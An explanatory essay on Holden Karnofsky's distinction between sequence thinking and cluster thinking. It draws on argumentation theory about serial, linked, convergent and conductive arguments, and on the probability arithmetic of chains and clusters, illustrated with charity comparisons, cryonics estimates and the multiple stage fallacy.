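# Cluster thinking and sequence thinking: weighing many reasons or following one chain on hard questions

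## What sequence thinking and cluster thinking are

Sequence thinking and cluster thinking are two ways of deciding a question that involves many uncertain considerations. Sequence thinking means building one model of the situation, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the question from several perspectives, noting which answer each one favours, and weighing those answers by how far each perspective deserves trust. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the contrast in a 2014 GiveWell blog post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. EA Forum's *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, a topic entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits Karnofsky with introducing the distinction. He did not claim it was original, and pointed to similar ideas such as the psychologist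 Philip Tetlock's work on "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one.

The choice between the two styles matters most where no proof or measurement can settle the question. GiveWell, for example, had to ask whether a dollar does more good buying bednets in sub-Saharan Africa, funding research on responses to climate change, or supporting work against the abuse of animals on factory farms. No experiment ranks these options, and a donor who chooses wrongly may never find out. On such questions, two careful people can start from the same facts and reach opposite answers because they combine the facts differently.

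### The two definitions

Karnofsky summarized sequence thinking as "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X". The thinker breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each, and reaches the conclusion that those guesses together imply. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), which goes from a list of propositions to a decision to sign up.

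Cluster thinking takes the form "Perspective 1 implies X; perspective 2 implies not-X", and so on for as many perspectives as the thinker has. The thinker then reaches a judgement by weighing them, allowing for the uncertainty in each. A perspective may be an elaborate model or just the crude observation that a plan resembles earlier plans that went badly. The thinker combines only the conclusions of these perspectives, never merging the perspectives themselves into a single account of the world.

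Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking is more common than sequence thinking. He regards both as workable approximations of an ideal way to combine beliefs.

### One decision, made both ways

The GiveWell post works through a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus. Charity B does basic research meant to raise the odds that humanity eventually colonizes space.

The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each charity. The estimate for Charity A uses the cost of a vaccination and the reduction in a child's risk of death. The estimate for Charity B uses the annual budget, a guess at how much the work raises the odds of colonization, and a guess at how many saved lives colonization would be worth. The thinker then lowers both figures to account for everything that might be wrong with them, and picks the charity with the higher one. The cluster thinker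 has the same estimates and doubts but uses them differently.

| Consideration | Sequence thinking | Cluster thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for Charity A | Cut by 50% for optimistic costs and evidence | Major point for A, because the estimate is unlikely to be badly wrong |
| Estimate for Charity B | Cut by 95% for speculative calculations | Minor point for B, because the estimate is very uncertain |
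| Competence of the organisation | A cut by 50%, B by 75% | Point for A |
| Expert opinion | B cut by 80% | Point for A |
| Track record of similar charities | B cut by 95% | Point for A |
| Decision | Charity B | Charity A |

Multiplied together, the discounts leave Charity A with a quarter of its starting figure and Charity B with 1/8,000 of its own. Charity B therefore wins whenever its starting figure is more than 2,000 times Charity A's, and a guess about the value of all future life in space can easily exceed that. If Charity B starts a million times ahead, it is still 500 times ahead after every discount. If the thinker then decides that colonization is worth ten times as much as they first supposed, the lead grows to 5,000 times, and the doubts about competence and track record matter even less.

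The cluster thinker gives the same large number very little weight. Charity B's lead after all the adjustments counts in its favour, but only as one point among several. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour Charity A, and the thinker is fairly confident in each of these signals.

Karnofsky pointed out that sequence thinking and cluster thinking both use calculation and intuition, though readers easily take one for calculation and the other for intuition. Both involve calculating expected value, meaning the size of each possible benefit multiplied by its probability. Both also rely on intuitive guesses, such as the value of colonizing space in sequence thinking and the trustworthiness of expert opinion in cluster thinking. They differ in how much a single uncertain number can affect the final decision.

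### Robustness and the cap on uncertain perspectives

Cluster thinking weights each perspective by its robustness. In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky describes robustness as the odds that his view would remain stable if he had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. For a model, it is the odds that the conclusion would stay roughly the same if someone improved the model. He concedes that the definition could be sharper. The opposite of robustness is what some writers call Knightian uncertainty, or model uncertainty, which is the possibility that a model contains a basic mistake or leaves out something important. Robustness also differs from precision, since a fragile model can produce an exact figure.

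*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a technical supplement to the post by Karnofsky (2014), illustrates the idea with two bets. The first pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so its expected value is $50. The second pays $100 if a certain business goes public. The bettor knows little about the business, guesses a 60% chance, and lowers the guess to 50% to be conservative, so the expected value is again $50. Further study would hardly change the first estimate but might change the second a lot. This difference matters when the bettor considers another perspective, such as their own record as an investor. If only a third of their past investments have paid off, that is a reason to doubt the business estimate but hardly a reason to doubt the coin estimate, so it can be reasonable to take the first bet and refuse the second.

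Cluster thinking limits how much an uncertain perspective can affect the conclusion, which Karnofsky calls sandboxing. For example, a low-certainty argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a low-certainty argument that it is 10 times as promising.

The supplement includes a formula that reproduces much of this behaviour. Let e₁, e₂ and so on stand for the values that different models assign to an action, and u₁, u₂ and so on for the standard deviation of each: roughly, how far the model's answer might move if someone corrected the model. If the possible corrections follow normal distributions and are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

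(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …).

Suppose a project's value is estimated at 10, with an uncertainty of 5, based on the record of similar projects, and at 1,000, with an uncertainty of 1,000, based on a speculative argument. The combined estimate is about 10.02. If the speculative estimate and its uncertainty both rise to 100,000, the combined estimate is almost exactly 10, so the larger claim has less influence. This happens only because the uncertainty grows with the claim. If the claim rises to 100,000 while its uncertainty stays at 1,000, the combined estimate rises to about 12.5, and a still larger claim would raise it further.

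So the formula yields a ceiling only under certain assumptions, and the cap is better understood as a working rule than as a theorem. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, pointed out another oddity in a comment on the GiveWell post. If one model gives 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and another gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100, the formula returns roughly 1,089, which is almost impossible under the second model. Karnofsky himself had warned that the formal model might be badly flawed and offered it to clarify his reasoning.

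Karnofsky applies the cap by treating a very uncertain estimate as nearly uninformative, whatever number it contains, and letting better-understood perspectives decide, such as what is known about charitable donations in general. He treats a shaky argument against an action the same way. This differs from habitually giving uncertain claims very low probabilities, which he rejects. He also shows what can go wrong when people avoid low probabilities. Someone hears that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives and feels too unsure of the subject to put the probability below one in a million. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴⁴ expected lives, so the person's confusion about the claim produces an overwhelming case for acting on it.

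The GiveWell post also describes a related idea called "regression to normality", which holds that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument must be before a cluster thinker takes it seriously. One way to apply this is to count conventional wisdom as one of the perspectives, so that at least one perspective always weighs against an unusual proposal. Karnofsky says that cluster thinking often comes with regression to normality but does not require it. A sequence thinker could build a similar penalty into a model, though in his experience few do.

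### Choosing an action without settling the facts

Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which is a narrower claim than that it leads to truer beliefs. The cluster thinker who picks the vaccination charity has reached no view on how likely space colonization is or how much it would be worth, and the choice fits many combinations of beliefs on those points. Similarly, in Karnofsky's example, someone who can buy Apple shares at half their market price can be confident that the purchase is a good idea without a clear picture of where the price will go. The method is therefore of limited use to someone who wants an explanation, because an adviser who uses it may recommend an option while admitting that they cannot say exactly why.

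The two styles also agree when one model is robust enough. Outside views, such as expert opinion and historical track records, are always somewhat uncertain, because experts are sometimes wrong and long trends sometimes end. A well-tested calculation can outweigh all of them together. Karnofsky writes in the GiveWell post that in some areas of science and engineering, a single line of reasoning is enough, and a cluster thinker who weighs the perspectives properly will follow it. The styles disagree when even the best available model might be missing something important.

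### Disagreement over what the terms mean

More than a decade later, people in the effective altruism movement still use the two terms, though not always in Karnofsky's sense. The forum user tlevin illustrates both his usage and a newer one. In *tlevin's Quick takes*, tlevin (2023) recommended making career decisions with a spreadsheet that has a column for each option and a row for each argument, which is cluster thinking much as Karnofsky described it. The argument that further study delays full-time work gave 10 points to taking a job, 3 to finishing a master's degree and 0 to law school. The usefulness of legal knowledge in policy work gave 5 points to law school and none to the other options. The method kept the most recent conversation from dominating and stopped the same argument from counting twice. tlevin treated the totals as an aid to judgement rather than a final answer.

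In February 2025 tlevin used "cluster thinking vs sequence thinking" to describe a disagreement with people at an effective altruism conference. They kept asking whether a policy or technical success would matter at all without some other, harder success. tlevin thought the first success could matter a great deal even if the harder one never came. Karthik Tadepalli replied that the distinction was still the best way to sort disagreements within the movement.

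Others in the discussion were less sure that it applied. One objected that a sequence thinker can include tlevin's scenario in a model and count its value there. A second participant agreed, but thought sequence thinkers were prone to draw causal diagrams with too few arrows, and so to conclude wrongly that some pieces were necessary and others useless. Someone then replied, suggesting that the definitions had drifted, because whether people use one model or several has no bearing on whether they leave out a mechanism they already foresee, and nobody had shown that sequence thinkers do this more often.

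The objection is correct about the definitions. A single model can contain several independent routes to a good outcome, and each of several perspectives can rest on its own fragile argument. Still, the newer usage has some basis in the original, because "A, and B, and C" reads naturally as a list of conditions that must all hold. Using separate words for the shape of an argument avoids the confusion. A chain is an argument whose conclusion loses its support if any one step fails. A cluster is a set of considerations that each bear on a conclusion separately, so losing one weakens the case but doesn't defeat it. Sequence thinking and cluster thinking are ways of deciding, and either can use arguments of both shapes.

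In a separate forum discussion of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, a critic made the more basic complaint that the distinction explains nothing because everyone uses both styles. Any such estimate strings assumptions together, the critic said, and an analyst can consult many kinds of evidence about each one. One reply was that the styles treat uncertainty differently. Suppose an important quantity has a best guess of 1. The final estimate is the same whether the plausible range runs from 0 to 2 or from −99 to 101, so an analyst who ranks options by that estimate alone ignores the difference. A more elaborate model could account for it, as Karnofsky's own formula does. In practice, then, a sequence thinker has to add an allowance for robustness deliberately, while a cluster thinker makes one by default.

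### Exploring with one style, choosing with the other

Karnofsky does not ask anyone to give up sequence thinking, and he suspects it is in shorter supply than cluster thinking. In a June 2014 comment on the GiveWell post, he recommended sequence thinking for exploration and cluster thinking for evaluation. An explicit model exposes its assumptions to criticism and can lead to ideas that convention would have suppressed, but he trusts weighing many perspectives more when the options are already known. GiveWell worked in roughly this way. Its staff worked hard to trace how a charity's activities lead to results and to estimate the cost per life saved, then gave those estimates limited weight in the final recommendation. Karnofsky thought the estimates had probably done more good by provoking debate and raising new questions than by ranking charities.

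He allows an exception for promising new ideas. Acting on an idea that is probably flawed can be worthwhile if doing so helps people test and improve it and does not crowd out better bets. He counts the founding of GiveWell as such a bet. Even then, he would use cluster thinking to judge how likely the idea is to be true.

AI debate and factored cognition are two proposals for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check directly. In AI debate, two systems argue for rival answers before a weaker judge. Factored cognition splits a question into small parts for separate answerers. Both depend on breaking reasoning into explicit pieces, and it is an open question how well either can handle an answer that rests on many modest considerations taken together.

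## How arguments are built: dependent steps and separate reasons

Whether an argument is a chain or a cluster depends on how its premises support its conclusion. Argumentation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies reasoning in ordinary language, distinguishes four structures. In a serial argument, each step depends on the one before. In a linked argument, the premises support the conclusion only when taken together. In a convergent argument, each premise supports the conclusion on its own. In a conductive argument, the reasoner weighs reasons for the conclusion against reasons for rejecting it.

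A simple test tells them apart: take away one premise and see how much support the conclusion has left.

| Structure | Example | After one premise goes |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | The road is icy, so the bus will be late, so Ana will miss her train. | Without the ice, there is no reason to expect a missed train. |
| Linked | The library closes at noon on Saturdays, and today is Saturday, so it closes at noon today. | Neither fact alone shows when the library closes today. |
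| Convergent | You should take your son to the film: you promised, the film is good, and you are free. | Without the film's quality, the promise and the free afternoon still count. |
| Conductive | The lawn needs mowing, but you should take your son to the film, because it suits children and its run ends today. | Losing a reason for going weakens the case. Losing the lawn strengthens it. |

Serial and linked arguments are chains, and convergent and conductive arguments are clusters. A linked argument is a chain even when it involves only one inference, because every premise is necessary.

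Both film examples adapt ones by Carl Wellman, the philosopher who coined the term "conduction". In *Conductive Arguments* (2016), Kevin Possin reviews Wellman's account and the long dispute that followed. Part of the dispute is whether an outweighed reason still counts. If someone has already mown the lawn, the case for the film seems stronger, which suggests that the need to mow it had been weakening the case. The University of Windsor attributes this view to philosophers who treat conductive reasoning as a separate kind, and names Jonathan Adler as a major challenger. On either view, the case for going can still hold if one reason in its favour is lost.

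Taking a premise away means no longer relying on it, which is different from supposing it is false. If a parent drops the premise that the film is good, they have one fewer reason to go. Learning that the film is dreadful would also give them a new reason to stay at home.

### Ropes, cables and accumulated probabilities

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Of Reasoning* (1785), contrasted demonstration, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, with probable reasoning, where they do not. He held that a chain of reasoning is no stronger than its weakest link. A demonstration needs only one argument, because a sound proof gives its conclusion complete support. Probable reasoning usually draws its strength from many arguments, none of which would be convincing alone. Reid compared such evidence to a rope of slender filaments that together carry a load no single filament could bear.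 His example was the evidence that Charles I and Oliver Cromwell existed, which is so strong that nobody looks for more. Reid thought probable reasoning could produce certainty, and he was as certain that Rome exists as he was of any proposition in Euclid.

In 1868 the American philosopher C. S. Peirce advised philosophers to imitate the successful sciences by starting from premises that people can examine and trusting the number and variety of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. He used a similar image for this kind of reasoning, a cable whose fibres may be very slender if they are numerous and "intimately connected". Susan Haack (2020) explains in *From the Chain to the Cable* that Peirce was criticising Descartes, who in Peirce's view relied on a single thread of inference modelled on mathematical proof.

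That last condition goes beyond convergence, because the reasons in a convergent argument can be unrelated, while the fibres in Peirce's cable also hold one another in place. Haack connects the image with Peirce's remarks on the decipherment of cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of ancient Mesopotamia and Persia. The first translations were guesswork, but eventually so many interlocking arguments supported them that Peirce thought "theory" was no longer the right word.

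In *Informal Inference*, a section of his 1870 book *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent*, the English theologian John Henry Newman argued that people become certain about concrete matters by accumulating independent probabilities. Each is too weak to settle the matter alone, and together they are too subtle and numerous to set out as formal syllogisms. His example was the belief that Great Britain is an island. People in Britain learn this as children, see it on every map and never hear anyone deny it, and the country's history and trade presuppose it. Few of them have sailed round the coast or met anyone who has. Newman thought their certainty was reasonable even though they could not write down an argument that fully justified it. The mind reaches it by "an unwritten summing-up", much as people tell two brothers apart without being able to say how. A judgement like this, whose grounds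 the person making it cannot fully state, is called tacit.

Newman acknowledged that the same evidence may amount to proof for one person and not for another. He also mentioned a statesman who supposedly thought Demerara, on the South American mainland, was an island, and the long-held belief that the earth stands still. People who held those beliefs may have felt just as sure as Newman did that Britain is an island. His account therefore explains how people become certain better than it explains when their certainty is justified.

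Wellman brought this kind of reasoning into logic in his 1971 book *Challenge and Response*. He defined conduction as reasoning from premises about a particular case to a conclusion about that same case, without proving the conclusion or appealing to other cases. The term covers arguments that give a single reason, give several reasons on one side, or weigh reasons on both sides. Later writers have mostly discussed the two-sided form, and "conductive" refers only to that form here.

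Wellman compared weighing reasons to judging which of two objects is heavier by holding one in each hand. A person can often tell without assigning a number to either. He admitted that no rule exists for checking the result. Someone who doubts it can only think the argument through again, a check he called "notoriously unreliable", and let other people criticize it.

### Hard cases

A mathematical proof seems to be the purest example of a chain. Reid held that one false step destroys the whole proof rather than reducing it to a probable argument. But evidence for a theorem can form a cluster. Reid noted that the mathematician John Wallis discovered important truths by generalizing from particular cases, and that a person can be certain a result is provable before anyone has proved it.

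Confidence in a finished proof also comes from separate checks. In his reply to David Hume's scepticism about reason, Reid describes examining one of Euclid's theorems repeatedly, finding no flaw, and learning that everyone else who examined it agreed. This fits poorly with his claim that a second proof of the same result is a kind of tautology. A second proof adds nothing for a reader who has understood the first perfectly, but it reassures an ordinary reader, who may have missed a mistake.

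A murder case built on circumstantial evidence is a series of required claims, each of which can rest on a cluster of evidence. The prosecution must establish that someone unlawfully killed the victim, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant had the necessary intent. If any of these claims fails, so does the murder charge, however strong the evidence for the others. The evidence might include a motive, a fingerprint, a phone record and a false alibi, and the case can survive if jurors discard the fingerprint.

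Reid thought that the agreement of many witnesses on many details could be as strong as a demonstrative proof, provided they had no chance to coordinate their stories. The same condition applies to physical evidence. If one dishonest detective supplied both the fingerprint and the phone record, exposing the detective discredits both. A juror who tests the case by setting aside one piece of evidence at a time will miss this, and should also try setting aside everything that came from the same source.

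Medical diagnosis raises a different difficulty, because a premise can be unnecessary to the case even though its falsehood would defeat the conclusion. Possin quotes an example by the philosopher David Hitchcock in which Susan's period is a few days late, her periods usually come regularly, she has several other signs of pregnancy, and she has recently had intercourse. Two common signs are absent, but the conclusion is that she is probably pregnant. Most of the signs could be left out without defeating the case, but the lateness and the regularity are linked, because a late period means little if the timing always varies. A doctor who doesn't know whether Susan has had intercourse can still reason from the other signs, but one who learns that she never has would normally look for another explanation.

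Hitchcock does not count this diagnosis as conductive, because the signs are evidence of pregnancy, not part of what it is to be pregnant. In *Appeals to Considerations*, Hitchcock (2013) has in mind conclusions that classify, evaluate, prescribe or interpret something on the basis of its features. In an example of Wellman's, which appears in ICAR's *Conductive Argument*, a man is tactless but still morally good because he is kind and has integrity. This example fits Hitchcock's description better, because kindness is part of what makes someone good. Both examples still count as clusters rather than chains, since each conclusion can hold even if one of its reasons fails.

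The reasons in a cluster can themselves be chains, and if those chains share a link, they can all fail together. Newman discusses Jean Hardouin, a French Jesuit scholar who claimed that thirteenth-century monks had forged much of classical Latin literature, including the *Aeneid* and the histories of Livy and Tacitus. The case for each work's authenticity includes a chain of copying that leads back to antiquity. Newman conceded that all of these chains pass through medieval copyists, so hundreds of manuscripts offer little protection if the copyists were dishonest. He answered that the monks were not capable of writing the works, an argument that does not depend on their honesty. Hardouin accepted some Latin works as genuine, and the disputed ones differed widely from known medieval writing.

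Real arguments often mix dependent steps and separate reasons in this way. To find out how fragile such an argument is, a reader has to apply the removal test to its sources as well as its stated reasons.

### Can every cluster be rewritten as a chain?

One objection to the whole distinction is that a cluster of separate reasons also appears to be a chain. Someone who weighs reasons on both sides and reaches a conclusion seems to assume that the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. If the reasoner states that assumption as a premise, the conclusion depends on it.

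The proposal comes from defenders of conductive arguments, who call the extra claim the on-balance premise. Yun Xie, in a chapter of Windsor Studies in Argumentation's *Rigour and Reason* (2020), sets out the fullest version, by the philosopher Hans Hansen:

1. There are several independent reasons for conclusion K.
2. Taken together, those reasons outweigh the considerations against K.
3. Therefore K, even though those considerations hold.
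4. Therefore K.

Hansen argued that without the second line, the reasoner has only two lists of reasons that support opposite conclusions. Trudy Govier, who did much to develop Wellman's idea, agrees. She holds that anyone who acknowledges the reasons against a conclusion and still draws it has accepted that the reasons for it are stronger.

Possin denies that conductive arguments are a distinct type, but he also rejects the added premise that the reasons for a conclusion outweigh the reasons against it. One of his objections is that this premise can be true while the conclusion remains unsupported. If the reasons for a conclusion K make it only 0.2 probable, and the reasons against make its negation only 0.1 probable, the reasons for K outweigh the reasons against it, but nobody should conclude K on that basis.

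His deeper objection uses a story by Lewis Carroll. Achilles gives the Tortoise two premises about a triangle and the conclusion that follows from them. The Tortoise accepts both premises but will not grant that if they are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles adds that conditional as a third premise. The Tortoise then asks why anyone who accepts all three must accept the conclusion, so Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, without end. Possin argues that the on-balance premise starts the same regress. The premise does not help someone who cannot see that the reasons are sufficient, and someone who can see this does not need it. He concludes that "the reasons for outweigh the reasons against" describes the reasoner's judgement and is not another reason for the conclusion.

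Hansen and Govier reply that the on-balance premise concerns a single argument, whereas a regress needs a general rule of inference. Possin answers that Achilles' extra premise also concerned a single case, one triangle. Derek Allen, another defender, treats the on-balance claim as a consequence of the argument's "warrant", an unstated licence to draw the conclusion, and so does not need it as a premise. Possin objects that appealing to such a licence merely asserts that the inference is legitimate, which is what the doubter wants to know.

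Hansen also argued from ordinary language that a speaker who introduces a consideration with "even though" presents it as the weaker one. Xie (2020), in *The Notion of On-balance Premise Reconsidered*, points to the sentence "I agree to take a walk even though I am tired". Here "even though" contrasts the tiredness with the decision to walk, so it does not show that the speaker has compared the tiredness with the reasons for walking.

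Govier's point about commitment still holds despite these objections, but it does not show that a cluster of reasons is a chain. Anyone who offers an argument accepts that its premises support its conclusion. Someone giving a geometrical proof accepts this too, and nobody lists that belief among the proof's premises.

In some cases a comparison is a premise. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a rescuer can save either White's life or Grey's leg. White would lose more by dying than Grey would by losing a leg, so the rescuer should save White. The premise compares two losses, not the strength of two arguments. Possin accepts the reasoning and classifies it as an ordinary linked argument with an unstated principle that one should cause the smaller loss. When considerations share a scale like this, stating the comparison makes the argument clearer.

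Possin turns clusters into linked arguments in a second way, by holding that each separate reason relies on an unstated generalization. For example, someone who wants voluntary euthanasia legalized because adults should be able to choose whether to live assumes that, other things being equal, the law should permit chosen practices. Separately, Possin rejects conduction as a distinct type of argument because he counts any argument whose premises don't guarantee its conclusion as inductive. He regards arguments that weigh both sides as incomplete position papers. Fairclough, in *Is "conductive argument" a single argument?*, also rejects the category, while Bermejo-Luque, in *Appraisal of Conductions*, defends conduction as a special type of inference. The removal test gives the same result whichever side is right, because pairing each reason with its generalization produces several small linked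 arguments, and if one fails, the others still support the conclusion.

### What the added premise hides

The rewritten argument looks more fragile than the reasoning it represents. Suppose a parent weighs the unmown lawn against three reasons for going to the film: the promise, the film's quality and the free afternoon. The on-balance premise is that these three together outweigh the lawn. If the film turns out to be poor, the rewritten argument fails as written because it has a false premise, even though the promise alone might be reason enough to go.

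The parent can repair the argument by weighing the remaining reasons again and writing a new premise. To cover every possible loss in advance, the parent would have to make a separate judgement for each combination of surviving reasons, which means 7 judgements for three reasons and 1,023 for ten. A genuine chain cannot be repaired this way. If the road is not icy, the remaining steps give no reason to think Ana will miss her train.

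The premise also does not show how reasons affect one another. Xie applies the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting a conclusion and undercutting an inference. The unmown lawn rebuts the conclusion because it is a reason against going to the film. If the son dislikes popular children's films, that undercuts an inference, because the claim that this film is ideal for children no longer supports going. Xie argues that an undercutting fact supports neither the conclusion nor its opposite, so there is nothing to weigh it against. A defender could reply that the reasoner should first discount any undercut reasons and then weigh the rest. That is sensible, but a statement that one side outweighs the other does not show whether the reasoner took the first step.

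The premise also does not show where the weights come from. Wellman held that there is no unit of logical force, and Xie concludes that "outweigh" remains a metaphor until someone explains how separate reasons add up. Yu and Zenker (2019), in *A Dialectical View on Conduction*, suggest that the principles behind such arguments stand in for parts of a ranking of values. Two parents can agree about the promise, the film and the lawn and still disagree about whether to go, because one of them cares more about keeping promises. Govier and Possin both say they have no formula for settling such a disagreement. If one parent writes "the promise outweighs the lawn" as a premise, the other can reject that premise but still does not know why the first parent believes it.

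## How probability behaves along a chain and across a cluster

Wellman held that there is no unit of logical force, and he may be right about a choice between keeping a promise and mowing a lawn. But when the question is factual and the reasons are evidence, probability theory provides a unit for weighing them. It also provides a rule for chains. The rules for weighing reasons and for following a chain lead to different kinds of mistake.

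### Multiplying along a chain

Suppose the road is icy on 80 mornings out of 100, and the bus is late on half of the icy mornings. Ice and a late bus then occur together on 40 mornings out of 100. The probability of both is the probability of the first (0.8) times the probability of the second given the first (0.5). Each further step adds a factor:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

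A chain of ten steps, each 0.95 likely given the steps before it, has a probability of about 0.60. At 0.8 per step, the probability is about 0.11. For the whole chain to have a probability of 0.90, the ten steps must average about 0.99.

If an outcome requires every step and nothing else, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. In other arguments, the steps are only one way to reach the conclusion, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the product. For example, a weak argument that icy roads will make Ana miss her train does not show that she will probably catch it, because she might also miss it by oversleeping.

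### Hanson's ten steps

Karnofsky's example of sequence thinking is Robin Hanson's 2009 argument for cryonics. The argument has ten steps, and revival as Hanson describes it requires all of them. The blogger Jeff Kaufman copied Hanson's probabilities into *Cryonics Probabilties*, a spreadsheet of such estimates.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization survives and its technology keeps improving | 0.8 | 80% |
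| The cryonics organisation or a successor keeps the customer frozen | 0.8 | 64% |
| Someone is willing and allowed to pay for revival | 0.8 | 51% |
| Scientists can model how the relevant brain cells work | 0.5 | 26% |
| Freezing has preserved the details those models need | 0.8 | 20% |
| Cheap scanners can record the brain in enough detail | 0.8 | 16% |
| Software can restore most connections broken by slicing and fractures | 0.8 | 13% |
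| Cheap computers can simulate the scanned cells in real time | 0.8 | 10% |
| The simulated person finds life worth living | 0.8 | 8.4% |
| The customer can identify with the simulation as much as with their own child | 0.8 | 6.7% |

The result is about 1 in 15, or 6.7%, which Hanson thought was enough. *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis* quotes his estimate that a 5% chance of revival is worth $125,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year, which was roughly the highest price for cryonics at the time. At that rate, a 6.7% chance is worth about $168,000.

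If Hanson overlooked a condition that has an even chance of holding, the total falls to 3.4%, worth about $84,000, and the most expensive option is no longer a good buy. In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky considered a larger error. If one step deserved a probability of 10⁻⁵, the calculation would be completely wrong. Replacing one of Hanson's 0.8s with that figure makes revival less likely than one in a million, however carefully he estimated the other nine steps.

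A single error in the other direction has less effect. Raising one of the 0.8s to 1 increases the total by only a quarter, to 8.4%. Karnofsky argued that missing steps and overestimated probabilities generally make people too confident that an unusual plan will work. But small errors repeated at every step can make the total either too high or too low. If the nine steps at 0.8 should each be 0.7, the total is 2%, and if they should each be 0.9, it is 19%.

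Kaufman's spreadsheet includes an example from 1989, in which Steven Harris gave optimistic and pessimistic values for each of thirteen steps in a chain. The two values for a step never differed by more than a factor of three, but the totals were about 15% and 0.2%. Gwern Branwen's *Plastination versus Cryonics* lists estimates from 0.2% to more than 85%. The highest, from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, assumes good preservation and working nanotechnology, which others treated as uncertain steps.

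### Steps that make one another likelier

The opposite error is to multiply the probabilities each step would have on its own, when the earlier steps would make the later ones more likely. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of a paediatrician who put the chance of a crib death in the Clark family at 1 in 8,500, then squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. Squaring is correct only if a first death leaves the chance of a second unchanged. Crib deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings. If a first death raised the chance of a second to 1 in 100, the correct figure would be 1 in 850,000.

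Cryonics estimates are open to the same error. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle points out that the survival of civilization, the survival of the cryonics organisation and the availability of resources for revival are highly correlated. If the organisation survives, civilization has survived too, and the resources are probably available. Hanson's first three steps are nearly the same conditions, and their probabilities multiply to 0.51. Suppose instead that the organisation's overall chance of surviving is 0.8, and that the chance of payment is 0.95 if it does. The three steps then contribute 0.76, and the total rises from 6.7% to about 10%. Hanson may already have allowed for this when he chose his numbers, although Kaufman remarked that the models he had copied from other people mostly "handwaved" independence.

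In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages. His main example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable, but he objected that Silver had probably pictured the later stages as they looked in August, without imagining how much Trump's passing four stages would change his view of the candidate.

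Yudkowsky named two further causes of low totals. People forget that several routes may lead to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to one. A forecaster who never assigns a step more than 0.8 cannot give a ten-step chain more than 11%, even if every step is nearly certain, and a sceptic can push that figure lower by adding steps.

He also called Kaufman's cryonics model an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities was already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. He had left out physical revival because he gave it less than a 0.1% chance. He had also decided in advance what overall probability would persuade him to sign up, so he had no motive to add extra steps. He conceded that it is hard to imagine a series of surprising successes and adjust enough for them.

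Kaufman defended the method by pointing to businesses that estimate sales by multiplying the rates at which customers pass from one stage to the next. He said this works well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count how many of the people who reach a stage go on to the next, so each rate is already conditional on reaching that stage. Cryonics has no such records, so the comparison supports the multiplication rule more than it supports guesses about the steps.

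People's estimates for the steps in a chain can imply a much lower probability than their estimate for the whole. In *Cryonics Chances* (2024), Hanson polled people on the chance of each of eight steps, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, and separately on the total chance that cryonics would work. Multiplying the typical answers for the steps gave a figure about 60 times smaller than the typical answer for the total. The poll cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, and Hanson treated the answers as very rough. His own estimates for the eight steps multiply to 4%.

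### Multiplying across a cluster

In a cluster, the considerations are evidence for one claim. Suppose half of 100 patients have a disease, and a certain sign appears in 40 of the 50 ill patients and 20 of the 50 healthy ones. Among patients with the sign, the odds of disease are 40 to 20, or 2:1, up from 1:1 among all patients. The odds double because the sign is twice as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. This factor of two is the sign's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

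The general rule follows from applying the multiplication rule twice, once supposing that the claim is true and once supposing that it is false, and dividing the first result by the second:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A second consideration multiplies the odds again, by a ratio that must, strictly, take the first into account. If the two are independent given whether the claim is true, each keeps the ratio it would have alone. Two honest witnesses meet this condition. Their reports agree because both saw the same event, and their mistakes are unrelated.

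Starting from even odds, six independent considerations that each double the odds bring them to 2⁶, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If one of the six is worthless, the odds are 32 to 1, or 97%. If it counts against the claim just as strongly, they are 16 to 1, or 94%. The starting odds matter more. If the claim was 10 to 1 against before the evidence, the same six considerations bring it to only 86%.

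A cluster can therefore lose a weak consideration without much harm, but one strong consideration on the other side can still defeat it. A new fact that is a thousand times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true would reduce the claim's probability from 98.5% to about 6%. Hitchcock's pregnancy diagnosis can fail this way.

### Considerations that overlap

The figure of 98.5% is correct only if the considerations are independent. Any use of this arithmetic to support the former GiveWell employee Jonah Sinick, who favoured many weak arguments over one relatively strong one, would depend on the same condition. But considerations often share a source, an assumption or a body of data. If six newspapers print the same agency report, a reader who treats them as six pieces of evidence is counting one report six times.

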